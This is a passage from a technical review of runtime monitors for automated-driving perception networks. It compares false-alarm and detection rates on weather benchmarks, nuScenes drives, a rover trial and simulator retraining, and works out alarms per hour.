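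If perception works well on a wet road and no response is needed, the flow's 65% detection rate becomes a 65% false-alarm rate. That is 23,400 alarm frames an hour, thirteen times as many as in clear weather (own arithmetic). Keser and colleagues count alarms on wet roads as successes and frames without an alarm as errors. They don't report how well a perception network handled the ACDC images, so the benchmark doesn't show which alarms were justified.

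The ranking of detectors depends on whether bad-weather images should be flagged. DINOv2 with average similarity flagged only 23% of the wet-road images, which counts against it in the weather tests but is an advantage over the flow if those images are harmless. It still flagged 70% of the images with real objects on the road, but this doesn't show that it recognises hazards. It found only 27% of the objects added to Cityscapes images, so it may have reacted to something else in the photographs with real objects, such as the streets. DINOv2's training collection also included Cityscapes and ACDC, which may have made the detector less likely to flag their bad-weather images.

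Developers whose operational design domain includes rain could add wet-road images to the reference set. The flow would then learn to treat such images as normal and should raise fewer alarms on them. The ACDC test used only clear-weather reference images, so it doesn't show how many false alarms this would prevent, or whether the detector would miss more real problems on wet roads.

### Detectors that read the segmentation network

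The benchmark also includes seven established detectors that use the perception network's own values. Keser and colleagues applied them to DeepLabV3+, a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. The table compares two of them, the nearest-neighbour method and GradNorm, with the Grounding DINO flow. GradNorm uses gradients, which describe how the network's output would respond to small changes in its weights.

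| Images | Nearest neighbour: FPR95 | GradNorm: FPR95 | Grounding DINO with flow: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects on the road | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Artificial objects added to images | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Heavy artificial fog | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Artificial rain | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

*From Keser and colleagues; lower values mean fewer missed shifts.*

The nearest-neighbour detector flagged only 6% of the images with artificial rain, compared with 5% of normal images. Its AUROC was 0.42, so it tended to score rainy images as slightly more familiar than dry ones. A driver would get about 2,160 alarm frames an hour in such rain and 1,800 in dry weather (own arithmetic). The detector would add few weather alarms, but its false-alarm rate on normal images is far too high and it misses most of the objects on the road.

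The detector rarely flagged the rain images, which is a failure only if the rain caused DeepLabV3+ to make errors. The researchers don't report segmentation quality on these images, so we can't tell whether the low detection rate is a safety problem. According to *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), most such detectors were also designed for classifiers that assign one label to the whole image, which may make them less effective on street scenes.

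GradNorm has the opposite pattern. It detected nearly all the artificial weather but missed 43% of the real objects and 94% of the added ones. Keser and colleagues think that it reacts more strongly to changes across the whole image than to a single object. A driver would be warned about nearly every rain shower, harmful or not, but not about many of the objects lying on the road.

The foundation-model features account for part of the difference. A flow using features from a SwinB network trained only on ImageNet had an FPR95 of 0.44 on real objects, compared with 0.16 for the version using Grounding DINO. On heavy artificial fog, the values were 0.35 and 0.00. Better features reduce the number of missed shifts at a fixed false-alarm rate, but they don't enable the detector to identify which shifts are harmful.

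### How harmful were the unfamiliar images?

One experiment compares the novelty score with perception quality. Keser and colleagues trained three DeepLabV3+ networks on Cityscapes and ran them on the Indian Driving Dataset, which shows different streets, vehicles and weather. They ranked the Indian images by the novelty score from the Grounding DINO flow and discarded the most novel ones in stages.

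| Images kept | ResNet-50: mean IoU | ResNet-50: mean accuracy | ResNet-101: mean IoU | ResNet-101: mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.58% | 62.84% | 45.85% | 65.10% |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.73% | 63.62% | 46.81% | 65.81% |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.86% | 64.82% | 48.35% | 66.54% |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.38% | 65.19% | 50.52% | 66.42% |

*From Keser and colleagues. Both measures are averages over the object classes.*

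Mean IoU rose at every stage, so the score contains some information about errors. The third network, based on MobileNetV3, improved from 34.22% to 38.36%. The researchers conclude that the detector finds images likely to cause errors, even though it has no access to the segmentation network.

The gain was small for the number of images discarded. With ResNet-50, removing three-quarters of the images raised mean IoU by 5.8 points and mean accuracy by 2.35. If we treat mean accuracy as a simple average over images, it was about 62% on the discarded images and 65% on the ones kept (own arithmetic). The network was therefore almost as accurate on the images the detector ranked as most unusual as on those it ranked as most familiar. For the other two networks, the last stage of filtering slightly lowered mean accuracy.

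Rejecting 75% of frames on the road would produce 27,000 alarm frames an hour at 10 frames per second (own arithmetic). Keser and colleagues acknowledge that removing the rejected images assumes a perfectly reliable handover to a perfectly reliable driver. The system would be of little use if the driver had to take control three-quarters of the time.

The ordinary threshold, which flags 5% of German images, would be stricter still. In the earlier version of the paper, the same flow had an FPR95 of 0 on the Indian images, so this threshold would flag practically all of them. An engineer deciding whether to sell the system in India should take this seriously, because a mean IoU of about 44% is poor. But a driver couldn't use an alarm that goes off for almost every image to work out which Indian streets are more dangerous than others.

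*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* warns that density models can also rate clean images of new places as unlikely and degraded images as likely, if the fine detail of the degraded images resembles the training data. A car could then raise an alarm on a clear but unfamiliar street and raise none when its lens is out of focus.

### Traffic signs, faulty pixels and generated weather

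Earlier work on artificial weather also found high false-alarm rates. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) tested three monitors on 79 collections of normal and altered images. One was the activation-box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues, applied to a small network that recognises 43 kinds of German traffic sign. In the published tests on these signs, it flagged between 61% and 100% of the normal images. If every frame contained a sign, even the lower rate would mean about 22,000 alarm frames an hour (own arithmetic).

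The settings probably account for much of this range, since the normal images always came from the same dataset. A second monitor, which tries to reconstruct each image, flagged none of the normal signs in the test with heavy artificial snow but 93% of them in the test with heavy artificial fog. The altered images cannot have caused this difference, because the false-alarm rate counts only normal ones. Ferreira and colleagues tried several configurations and had to choose some thresholds themselves because the original papers gave none.

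They also measured how well the system performs when it discards the classifier's answer after every alarm. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for random ones. On normal traffic signs, the classifier scored 0.96 alone and 0.64 with the best of the three monitors, the activation-box monitor. The monitors rejected so many correct answers that they made the system worse in normal conditions. The classifier was small and simple, so the exact figures may not apply to a modern driving network.

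A fault in the camera may trigger a detector without affecting perception much. *On the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Camera-based Systems* (Huber, 2024) tests detectors with ageing image sensors, dirty lenses, bad weather and motion blur. All the detectors had weaknesses, and changing a single pixel could noticeably affect their performance. The published summary gives no alarm rates. But a faulty pixel appears in every frame, so if it pushes the novelty score over the threshold, the alarm could last until someone repairs the camera.

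At a software-testing conference in April 2026, researchers presented a benchmark of nine detectors on simulated and real driving images. They generated the shifts with three weather transformations and four adversarial attacks, which are small image changes designed to mislead a network. Detectors based on distances between features performed best overall, closely followed by density models. Detectors that reconstruct the image were less consistent.

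The poor nearest-neighbour results in Keser's benchmark came from different features, so they don't necessarily contradict this. When Keser and colleagues used CLIP's largest convolutional version, average similarity had an FPR95 of 0.24 on real road objects, almost the same as the Gaussian mixture's 0.23. A simple distance can therefore work well with suitable features. The 2026 ranking is based on generated shifts, even where the original driving images were real, so it doesn't show which detector would avoid false alarms on a real wet road.

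The 2026 benchmark reports AUROC and F1, among other measures. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of shifts detected, and it depends heavily on how common the shifts are. A detector that catches 95% of shifted frames and flags 5% of normal ones has an F1 of 0.95 if half of the test frames are shifted. If one frame in 1,000 is shifted, its F1 falls to about 0.04, because fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct (own arithmetic).

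## Recorded city driving: false alarms at a fixed detection rate, and detection at a fixed alarm rate

Unlike the weather benchmarks, recorded drives with labelled road users can show whether a perception network was failing on the images that set off an alarm. The widely used nuScenes dataset contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, labelled twice a second. Two teams used it to test monitors in 2026. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati set their monitor to catch 95% of perception errors and measured the false alarms. In *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings*, Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues allowed a false-alarm rate of 1% or 5% and measured how much their monitor caught.

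### Five statistics per channel

TRIM monitors CenterPoint, a network that finds objects in lidar data. A lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and CenterPoint turns the resulting points into a map of the car's surroundings seen from above. Each layer of the network produces many versions of this map, called channels, which respond to different patterns and have one activation per location.

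Processing complete maps from several frames would take a lot of computation, so TRIM reduces each channel to five numbers: its mean, standard deviation, maximum, 5th percentile and 95th percentile. The full version does this for an early layer with 128 channels and two later layers with 256 each, which gives 3,200 numbers per frame. The best version leaves out the last of these layers and uses 1,920.

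A small temporal network then combines the numbers from four successive frames spanning 1.5 seconds. It uses only the current and earlier frames, so it could run during a drive. Its output, between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that CenterPoint has missed something. This step takes about 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and CenterPoint needs no retraining.

### Predicting a miss instead of measuring novelty

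To train the monitor, the researchers labelled a frame as an error if CenterPoint missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to each side. An object counts as missed if no detection of the right class lies within three metres of its centre on the ground. Objects that CenterPoint detected but misplaced by more than three metres therefore also count as missed.

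TRIM thus predicts missed objects. Unlike a shift detector, it learns from examples which activations tend to accompany a miss. In *SENA*, Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues also try to detect errors instead of novelty, but for image classifiers. The distinction between errors and novelty matters because a model can make errors even in familiar scenes. For example, CenterPoint may miss a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van, which is an everyday sight.

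The tests include a nearest-neighbour detector as a pure novelty score for comparison. It measures how far a frame's 3,200 numbers are from those of the 50 most similar training frames without a miss. For all the monitors, a false alarm is an alarm on a frame in which CenterPoint missed nothing in the corridor.

### How many false alarms the monitors raised

The test set consists of 150 scenes that the researchers kept out of training. It has 6,019 frames, or about 50 minutes of driving, and 918 of the frames (15.25%) contain a miss. At two frames a second, an hour of such driving has 7,200 frames, about 6,100 of them without a miss (own arithmetic).

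| Monitor | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% detection | False-alarm frames per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.617 | 87.4% | 5,330 |
| Single frame, three layers | 0.679 | 82.6% | 5,040 |
| Single frame, two layers | 0.686 | 81.8% | 4,990 |
| Four frames, three layers | 0.692 | 82.7% | 5,050 |
| Four frames, two layers | 0.704 | 75.9% | 4,630 |

*Rates from TRIM; the last column is own arithmetic at 2 frames a second.*

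A device that fired at random on 95% of frames would produce about 5,800 false-alarm frames an hour, and even the best monitor produces only a fifth fewer. Using several frames lowered the false-alarm rate by six points with two layers but not at all with three, so its benefit is also uncertain. The researchers compared seven combinations of layers on the test scenes, so the best combination's advantage may be partly luck.

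Learning from errors reduces false alarms. At one setting, the nearest-neighbour detector caught 66.1% of the frames with a miss and raised false alarms on 50.5% of the frames without one. The best temporal monitor, at its standard threshold, also caught 66.1% on average but raised false alarms on 37.0%. This reduces false-alarm frames from about 3,080 an hour to 2,260 (own arithmetic).

Accepting more missed errors makes the monitor quieter:

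| Frames with a miss detected | False-alarm rate | False-alarm frames per hour | Share of alarm frames with a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 1,460 | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 3,060 | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 3,920 | 20% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 4,630 | 18% |

*Best temporal monitor in TRIM; the last two columns are own arithmetic at 2 frames a second.*

Since 15% of all frames contain a miss, an alarm at the 95% setting gives a driver little new information. At 99% detection, every version of the monitor fired on more than 91% of the frames without a miss.

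The hourly figures are lower than those for camera monitors only because of the frame rate. At 10 frames a second, the 95% setting would give about 23,200 false-alarm frames an hour. At either rate, the alarm would be on for about 47 minutes of every hour (own arithmetic). Counting episodes could give a small number without making the alarm any better for a driver, because an alarm that hardly ever stops can count as a single episode.

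These results are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the test labels to find the threshold for each detection rate. Even with the threshold fixed at 0.5, the best monitor's false-alarm rate had a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points across training runs that differed only in their random seed. Retraining the same monitor on the same data could therefore change the number of falsely flagged frames by hundreds an hour.

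### Crowded scenes and sparse data

A simple alternative to TRIM is to raise an alarm whenever CenterPoint's detections have low confidence scores. The researchers tried this with the highest score in each frame, and it did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.436. They think this is because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, so at least one usually gets a high score.

This also suggests why the false-alarm rate stays high. A crowded street changes the activations whether or not CenterPoint finds everyone on it. Suppose 40% of frames are crowded, and 25% of these and 8.75% of the rest contain a miss. Then 15.25% of all frames contain a miss, as in the test set. A monitor that fired on every crowded frame would catch 66% of the frames with a miss and raise false alarms on 35% of the frames without one (own arithmetic). This is about as good as TRIM's best monitor at its standard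 threshold, although the hypothetical monitor has no information about individual misses. The published tests don't compare frames with equal numbers of objects, so they can't show how much of TRIM's performance comes from detecting crowds.

Sparse data cause a similar problem. Distant and partly hidden objects reflect few laser pulses, which makes a miss more likely, but CenterPoint often detects them anyway. Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024), in *Integrity Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, suggest that sparse, distant areas make a monitor less reliable when it covers the whole scene. In their tests, they restricted the monitor to an ellipse around the car.

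TRIM computes its five statistics over the whole activation map, but its label concerns only the corridor ahead. If a map has 16,384 locations and a missed pedestrian changes the activation at four of them by 1, the channel's mean changes by 0.0002. A row of parked cars outside the corridor that changes 400 locations by the same amount changes the mean 100 times as much (own arithmetic). The maximum changes only if the pedestrian affects the highest value on the map.

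The percentiles may contribute even less. In *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues found that far fewer than 1% of the activations in CenterPoint's last backbone layer were non-zero. In a channel that sparse, with no negative values, the 5th and 95th percentiles are both zero on every frame.

Complete activation maps keep the locations, and they worked better in the study that used the ellipse, with an AUROC of 0.809 on nuScenes compared with 0.732 for a similar set of pooled statistics. TRIM discards the locations so that it can process several frames with little computation.

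### The same alarms under three definitions

The group's earlier monitors seem to have had far fewer false alarms, but those studies defined errors more broadly. In the study of sparse activations, a frame counted as an error if any labelled object around the car was missed. In the study with the ellipse, only objects from 20 metres behind the car to 30 metres ahead, and within 10 metres on either side, counted. Both studies required a detected box to overlap the true one by at least 0.7, which is much stricter than TRIM's three-metre rule.

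| Where a miss counts | Frames with a miss | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | False-alarm frames per hour | All alarm frames per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere around the car | 98% | 86.3% | 13.5% | 19 | 6,110 |
| In an ellipse around the car | 75% | 86.5% | 46.7% | 840 | 5,510 |
| In the corridor ahead (TRIM) | 15% | 90.0% | 64.2% | 3,920 | 4,910 |

*CenterPoint on nuScenes, from the three studies. The first row is for a monitor that combines several layers. The last two columns are own arithmetic at 2 frames a second.*

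All three systems would sound an alarm on most frames, so a driver would hardly notice the difference between them. False alarms rise from 19 to 3,920 an hour mainly because, under the narrower labels, missing a car on the far side of a junction no longer justifies an alarm. The 13.5% in the first row applies to only about 2% of frames, so a low false-alarm rate there means little for the driver.

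Even the corridor label can include misses that require no response. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a nuScenes scene in which a detector missed the vehicle directly ahead for 38 frames. Avoiding that vehicle by braking alone would have required an emergency stop at 10 m/s², but a gentle lane change would also have been enough. The detector missed another object about 4.3 metres to the side, on the opposite side of the road. If that object was less than 50 metres ahead, TRIM would count it as a miss too, and an alarm would be correct by the label even though the driver might not have needed to respond.

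For camera-based monitors, the group instead labelled a frame as an error if its mean average precision, a combined score for the detected objects, fell below 0.5. Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this cut-off in *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*. On KITTI, one monitor's AUROC was 0.950 with a cut-off of 0.4 and 0.638 with one of 0.7. The stricter cut-off counts many minor mistakes, such as missing a distant car, as errors that the monitor has to recognise.

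The same study shows that a monitor trained on errors can still fail in new surroundings. The researchers trained monitors on KITTI and tested them on BDD100K, using the same object detector on both. Three of the four monitors missed no errors, but only because they put most frames in the error class, and their AUROCs were between 0.38 and 0.50. The fourth, which used pooled statistics, kept a little of its ability, with an AUROC of 0.58, and missed 2% of the errors. TRIM uses similar statistics, but the TRIM paper tests it only on nuScenes and with one detector, so its false-alarm rate in another city is unknown.

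### A supporting signal

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati present TRIM as a supporting signal that takes little compute, to be combined with other evidence rather than used alone as an alarm. This restriction is sensible, because a car that acted on alarms for 47 minutes an hour would be useless. *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, a survey by Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, describes two possible responses to an alarm. A car at automation level 3, which may ask its driver to take over, can hand back control. A level 4 car, which has to cope without a driver's help, can begin a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over.

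The car could raise fewer false alarms if it responded only when both TRIM and a second monitor fired. If the second monitor, perhaps one that compares lidar with camera images, fires on 5% of harmless frames, and the two monitors' errors are independent, adding TRIM at its 80% setting would halve the second monitor's false alarms but also discard a fifth of its correct ones (own arithmetic). The reduction in false alarms would be smaller if crowded streets set off both monitors together, as they may well do.

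The monitor could also be used for early warning. When the researchers trained it to predict a miss half a second ahead, AUROC was 0.697, about the same as for the current frame. They caution that persistent errors may explain part of this. If CenterPoint is missing a cyclist now, it will probably still miss the cyclist half a second later, so a correct prediction doesn't necessarily give the driver extra time.

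### Starting from a false-alarm budget

Fertig and colleagues start from the burden of false alarms. Their monitor flags unusual objects for later analysis, often by the manufacturer, and doesn't intervene in the driving. People can examine only a limited number of the flagged objects.

The monitor receives the list of tracked objects derived from the car's perception network, with each object's position, speed and direction over time, but not the network's activations. An existing detection and tracking system produced the tracks from real nuScenes lidar recordings. The researchers kept tracks with at least eight time steps, which left 18,253 for training and 3,841 for testing.

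A separate network learns what ordinary tracks look like by a method called JEPA, or joint embedding predictive architecture:

1. Hide four time steps of a track.
2. Give the incomplete track to one encoder and the complete track to a second, whose weights are a running average of the first one's.
3. Train a small predictor, together with the first encoder, to work out the second encoder's internal values for the hidden steps.

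This requires no examples of errors. After training, the first encoder turns each new track into 32 numbers, and a standard outlier test compares them with those of the training tracks. The resulting novelty score is based on the encoder's activations, not the driving network's.

Fertig and colleagues created artificial anomalies because they knew of no public dataset with labelled anomalies in object tracks. They changed the speed at one time step of a track by about 5 m/s (18 km/h). Half of the test set is normal tracks and half is altered copies. The monitor detected 23.4% of the altered tracks at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 52.9% at 5%. The same outlier test applied directly to the tracks detected 1.0% and 5.2%, no better than chance, so the encoder accounts for nearly all of the success.

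The false positives are more realistic than the anomalies because they come from real, unaltered tracks. But nobody checked those tracks for tracking errors, so some of the alarms counted as false may have been correct.

These percentages refer to tracks, not frames. If the 3,841 test tracks come from 150 scenes, as TRIM's test frames do, an hour contains about 4,600 tracks. A 1% rate would then mean 46 false alarms an hour, or one every 78 seconds, and a 5% rate would mean 230 an hour (own arithmetic). Fertig and colleagues conclude that the monitor still works within a strict false-alarm budget, but they give that budget only as a percentage. Even the 1% rate would be far too high for a driver, and for a large fleet it could also overwhelm the people who analyse the flagged tracks.

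Real errors would also be much rarer than in the test, so only a tiny share of these alarms would be correct.

### Two ends of one curve

TRIM fixes the detection rate and reports the false alarms, while Fertig and colleagues mostly fix the false-alarm rate and report detection. Evaluating both monitors both ways shows how much this choice affects how well they appear to perform.

| Reading | TRIM, best monitor | JEPA monitor |
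|---|---|---|
| Detection at 1% false alarms | about 3% (estimate) | 23.4% |
| Detection at 5% false alarms | about 14% (estimate) | 52.9% |
| False alarms at 50% detection | 23.9% | about 5% |
| False alarms at 95% detection | 75.9% | 52.8% |

*The estimates are own arithmetic. They extend a curve fitted to TRIM's four published points, assuming normally distributed scores.*

The JEPA monitor looks useful at a 1% false-alarm rate but not at 95% detection, where it flags more than half of all normal tracks. TRIM could also meet a 1% limit, but it would then miss nearly all the errors it is meant to detect. The table doesn't show that JEPA is the better method, since a sudden jump of 18 km/h in one track is probably easier to detect than a missing pedestrian in a whole scene.

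The rate each team holds fixed suits the person or system that receives the alarm. In their study of camera monitors, Yatbaz and colleagues argue that missed errors should be kept to a minimum, even if this means some unwanted interruptions, because a single missed error can cause a crash. Engineers who collect unusual cases can accept missing three-quarters of them if similar cases will turn up again.

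How much a stricter false-positive limit lowers F1 also depends on the traffic situation. *EvoEye* (2026) tests a driving monitor at target false-positive rates of 5% and 1% in two scenarios with computer-controlled vehicles. Tightening the limit from 5% to 1% lowered the initial monitor's F1 only slightly in one scenario, from 30.1% to 29.1%, but from 67.8% to 39.0% at an unprotected intersection. Additional data aimed at the monitor's weaknesses raised F1 at the intersection to 61.5% at the same 1% limit.

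## Test vehicles: alarms on normal drives and retraining on flagged scenes

When a vehicle drives itself, researchers can judge an alarm directly by checking whether the unusual image led to trouble. *MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) did this with a small rover on an indoor track, and *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) used a full-size Volkswagen. Neither tested a monitor that compares the driving network's activations with those from training, so their results are only indirect evidence about shift detectors.

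### A rover on an indoor track

The LeoRover is a four-wheeled robot with a top speed of about 0.4 metres a second. A neural network steers it between lines of coloured tape, using a camera that records about 10 images a second. Ayerdi and colleagues recorded normal driving on two circuits that were new to the network. They made 37 recordings on the first, averaging 36 seconds, and 35 on the second, averaging 24 seconds (my calculation). Each recording covered about one lap. They then ran 11 monitors on the recordings.

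Five of these are versions of their own method, MarMot, which alters each image and checks whether the steering responds as it should. If the network steers 10 degrees left, it should steer 10 degrees right on the mirror image. If it steers only 7 degrees right, the score is 3. The other versions darken the image, blur it, add noise or change the contrast, and check whether the steering stays the same.

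Four monitors are autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. They take only the camera image as input and use the reconstruction error as their score. The last two measure how much predictions of the steering angle vary. One compares the predictions of ten separately trained driving networks. The other, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network 16 times with randomly chosen units switched off.

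Ayerdi and colleagues set each threshold at 1.1 times the highest score the monitor reached on seven laps of the first circuit, and left those laps out of the test. A filter combined the last ten scores to prevent alarms from single odd frames. As with value ranges, a threshold set from so few laps can cause false alarms. Without the 10% margin, up to one in eight normal laps on the first circuit could raise a false alarm, even if all the laps were exchangeable (own arithmetic).

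A lap counts as one false alarm if the score crosses the threshold at any point. Further alarms on the same lap don't count, because the team assumed the first would already have triggered a response.

| Monitor | Normal laps, first circuit | Normal laps, second circuit | Harmless changes, first circuit | Harmless changes, second circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarMot, mirrored image | 0% | 8.6% | 22% | 44% |
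| MarMot, darker image | 0% | 0% | 22% | 33% |
| MarMot, blurred image | 0% | 0% | 11% | 11% |
| MarMot, added noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| MarMot, changed contrast | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Ten driving networks | 7% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0% | 0.3% | 16% | 20% |
| Three other autoencoders | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Share of recordings with a false alarm, from Ayerdi and colleagues. The paper gives 10% for the mirrored image, but three alarms in 35 laps is 8.6%. The 0.3% is own arithmetic, from one alarm in ten repetitions of the test.*

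The second circuit had broken lines and an extra line inside the track, and none of its laps were used to set the thresholds. This may be why the mirror test raised false alarms only there.

### What counting by lap conceals

The 8.6% rate is the share of laps with an alarm, so it is not directly comparable to the per-frame rates in earlier sections, even though the numbers are similar. The 35 laps lasted about 14 minutes, so three alarms amount to at least 13 or so an hour, since a second alarm on the same lap would not count. The per-frame rate would be 0.036%, or 13 alarm frames an hour, if each alarm lasted one frame, and about 8.6%, or 3,090 alarm frames an hour, if each lasted a whole lap (own arithmetic).

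The percentage also depends on how long the recordings are. If alarms occurred at random 13 times an hour, about 8% of 24-second laps and 89% of ten-minute drives would contain at least one (own arithmetic).

Recording length varies within the experiment too. On the first circuit, the mirror test raised an alarm in 50% of recordings with harmless image filters and 53% of those with slightly faulty driving networks. The filter recordings averaged 20 seconds and the faulty-network recordings 91 seconds, so the counted alarms came to about 90 and 21 an hour, respectively (own arithmetic).

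Several monitors had no false alarms on normal laps, but the test laps lasted only 32 minutes in total, so the true rate could be as high as 5.6 alarms an hour (own arithmetic, 95% limit). The rover covered at most 770 metres in that time, which a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a minute. A car passes far more new scenery per hour, so scenery could set off alarms more often.

Some of the monitors that raised few false alarms also detected very little. One autoencoder raised no alarms on any recording, including those in which the rover left the track. The mirror test caught 35% of the failures caused by image filters on the first circuit and 65% on the second.

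The last two columns of the table come closest to benign shift in this experiment. The team shone a torch, dimmed the light, covered a line or placed an obstacle by the track, mildly enough that the rover still completed the lap. On the second circuit, the mirror test's counted alarms rose from 13 an hour on normal laps to about 89 (own arithmetic). There were only nine such recordings, so the 95% interval for the 44% rate runs from 14% to 79% (own arithmetic).

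The rover counted as failing only if both front wheels crossed the line. An alarm raised when only one had crossed therefore counted as false, even though a cautious driver might have wanted to intervene.

### A person lying in a car park

Aslam and colleagues fitted a Volkswagen ID.3 with a roof box of sensors and drove it in a car park in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, Germany. Their anomaly monitor uses autoencoders and related image-generating networks to check whether a camera image resembles the perception system's training data. Their function monitor compares the object lists from a camera network and a lidar network, and neither monitor reads activations.

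In the anomaly test, a person lay on the ground in the car's path. The perception system's training data included pedestrians, but none lying down. The monitor flagged the scene, the car made an emergency stop, and the system saved the recording. After the team retrained the perception model with that recording, the monitor no longer flagged the person or triggered an emergency stop.

The only retraining the paper mentions is of the perception model. That would not change a monitor that takes only images as input, so the team presumably updated the monitor too.

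The first alarm was correct by the strictest definition, because the car had to stop. Retraining removed this useful alarm, which is safe only if the perception network now finds the person reliably and the car brakes in response. The paper also describes a case closer to a false alarm, a cyclist doing a wheelie. An alarm adds little there if the network has already found the cyclist.

The function monitor stopped the car for a box with a picture of a car on it. The camera network classified the picture as a truck, while the lidar network found no vehicle. To avoid needless alarms, this monitor ignores disagreements outside a safety zone that depends on the car's speed and steering.

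Aslam and colleagues call the evaluation qualitative. They report neither hours of normal driving nor a false-alarm rate, and they tested the two monitors separately. The trial shows that an alarm can disappear after retraining, but not how many other alarms disappear or whether new ones appear. The team plans quantitative tests on public roads.

### Retraining in a simulator

Stocco and Tonella (2020), in *Towards Anomaly Detectors that Learn Continuously*, had already measured the effect of retraining on false alarms. They used an autoencoder to monitor a simulated car and retrained it in four steps:

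1. Record the frames that the autoencoder flags during a drive.
2. Check whether the car was driving well, either because Monte Carlo dropout showed little disagreement or because the car was within 1.5 metres of its ideal path.
3. If it was, treat the frame as a likely false alarm and add copies of it to the autoencoder's training images.
4. Retrain the autoencoder and leave the driving network unchanged.

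In sunny weather, likely false alarms fell from 65 frames to one, or from 5.12% to 0.09% of frames. At 10 frames a second, that is from about 1,840 alarm frames an hour to 32. In light rain, they fell from 143 frames to 13, or from about 4,850 an hour to 380 (own arithmetic). Judging by the percentages, each test had only about 1,100 to 1,300 frames, or roughly two minutes of driving.

Stocco and Tonella (2021), in *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, extended the test to three simulated tracks. They gave more weight in training to images the autoencoder reconstructed badly, rather than copying those images. With the largest autoencoder, which compresses each image to 16 numbers, likely false alarms fell from an average of 149 frames per track to 11 or 3, depending on how they judged the driving. With one of the smallest,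 which compresses each image to two numbers, likely false alarms on the mountain track fell only from 91 to 88 frames when they judged the driving by dropout.

Retraining can also create false alarms. With the older copying method, one autoencoder began to flag a stretch of about 200 frames on the lake track that it had previously accepted. This is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old material while it learns new material. Weighting the images reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

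All these tests ran in a simulator. Stocco and Tonella say they could not use recordings of real driving because recordings would not show whether their network would have failed. The rover experiment suggests that simulator results may not carry over to physical vehicles. When Ayerdi and colleagues tested the same type of autoencoder in this simulator, it caught every failure caused by bad weather, with an average false-alarm rate of 17%. On the rover, it caught only about 10% of the failures caused by changed images or surroundings.

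### The next new marking

Stocco and Tonella retested their autoencoders on the same tracks, in the same kind of weather that had caused the false alarms. The improvement therefore applies to kinds of variation already covered in retraining. Retraining on repainted lines in one city may prevent false alarms on similar lines elsewhere, but not on lines with a new colour or pattern. Widening value ranges, as Cheng did on the race track, wouldn't cover such a large change either.

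The Good-Turing formula gives a rough estimate of how many false alarms would remain after retraining. If engineers sorted 1,000 false alarms by cause and found 120 causes that occurred only once, then about 120 in 1,000, or 12%, of the original detector's future false alarms would have causes missing from the collection. Even if retraining stopped the alarms from every known cause, a detector with 45 false episodes an hour would still have about five (own arithmetic). New car models and road layouts would keep adding causes.

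A trained monitor can also miss failures caused by markings that were absent from its training data. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) describes a monitor for a network that steers taxiing aircraft. Yellow lines on a test runway caused the steering network to fail, but the monitor predicted these failures poorly because its training data had no runways with yellow lines. The paper recommends updating such monitors continually.

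A monitor that receives only images may tolerate different variations than the driving network does, so it can flag scenes the network handles well and accept scenes it handles badly. In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) try to address this mismatch with a monitor that measures which pixels most affect the network's steering. They tested it only in simulation.

### Hazards labelled as harmless

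If a dangerous scene enters the training data as a false alarm, the detector learns not to flag it. Stocco and Tonella warn that this can happen when the car drives acceptably through a scene that should have raised an alarm. Their test of driving quality measures only steering, so a car that stays in the middle of its lane would pass even if its network missed a pedestrian on the kerb.

Monte Carlo dropout may not identify such scenes either. In the rover experiment, its score stayed below the alarm threshold in all 122 recordings in which changed images or surroundings caused the rover to leave the track. Stocco and Tonella's lower threshold, the 95th percentile of normal scores, would probably catch some of these failures. But on the first circuit, dropout's AUROC for such failures was 0.17 for image filters and 0.02 for changed surroundings, which means that its predictions usually disagreed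 more on normal laps than on laps that ended in failure.

Labelling a few hazardous frames as normal can be enough to stop a detector from flagging similar ones. In a value-range monitor, a single frame widens the accepted range permanently. If a unit's highest training activation was 0.6 and a hazardous frame produced 0.9, the monitor will then accept every value up to 0.9 for that unit, whatever the cause. A nearest-neighbour detector that uses the 50th closest training image needs about 50 similar frames, which a five-second recording supplies (own arithmetic).

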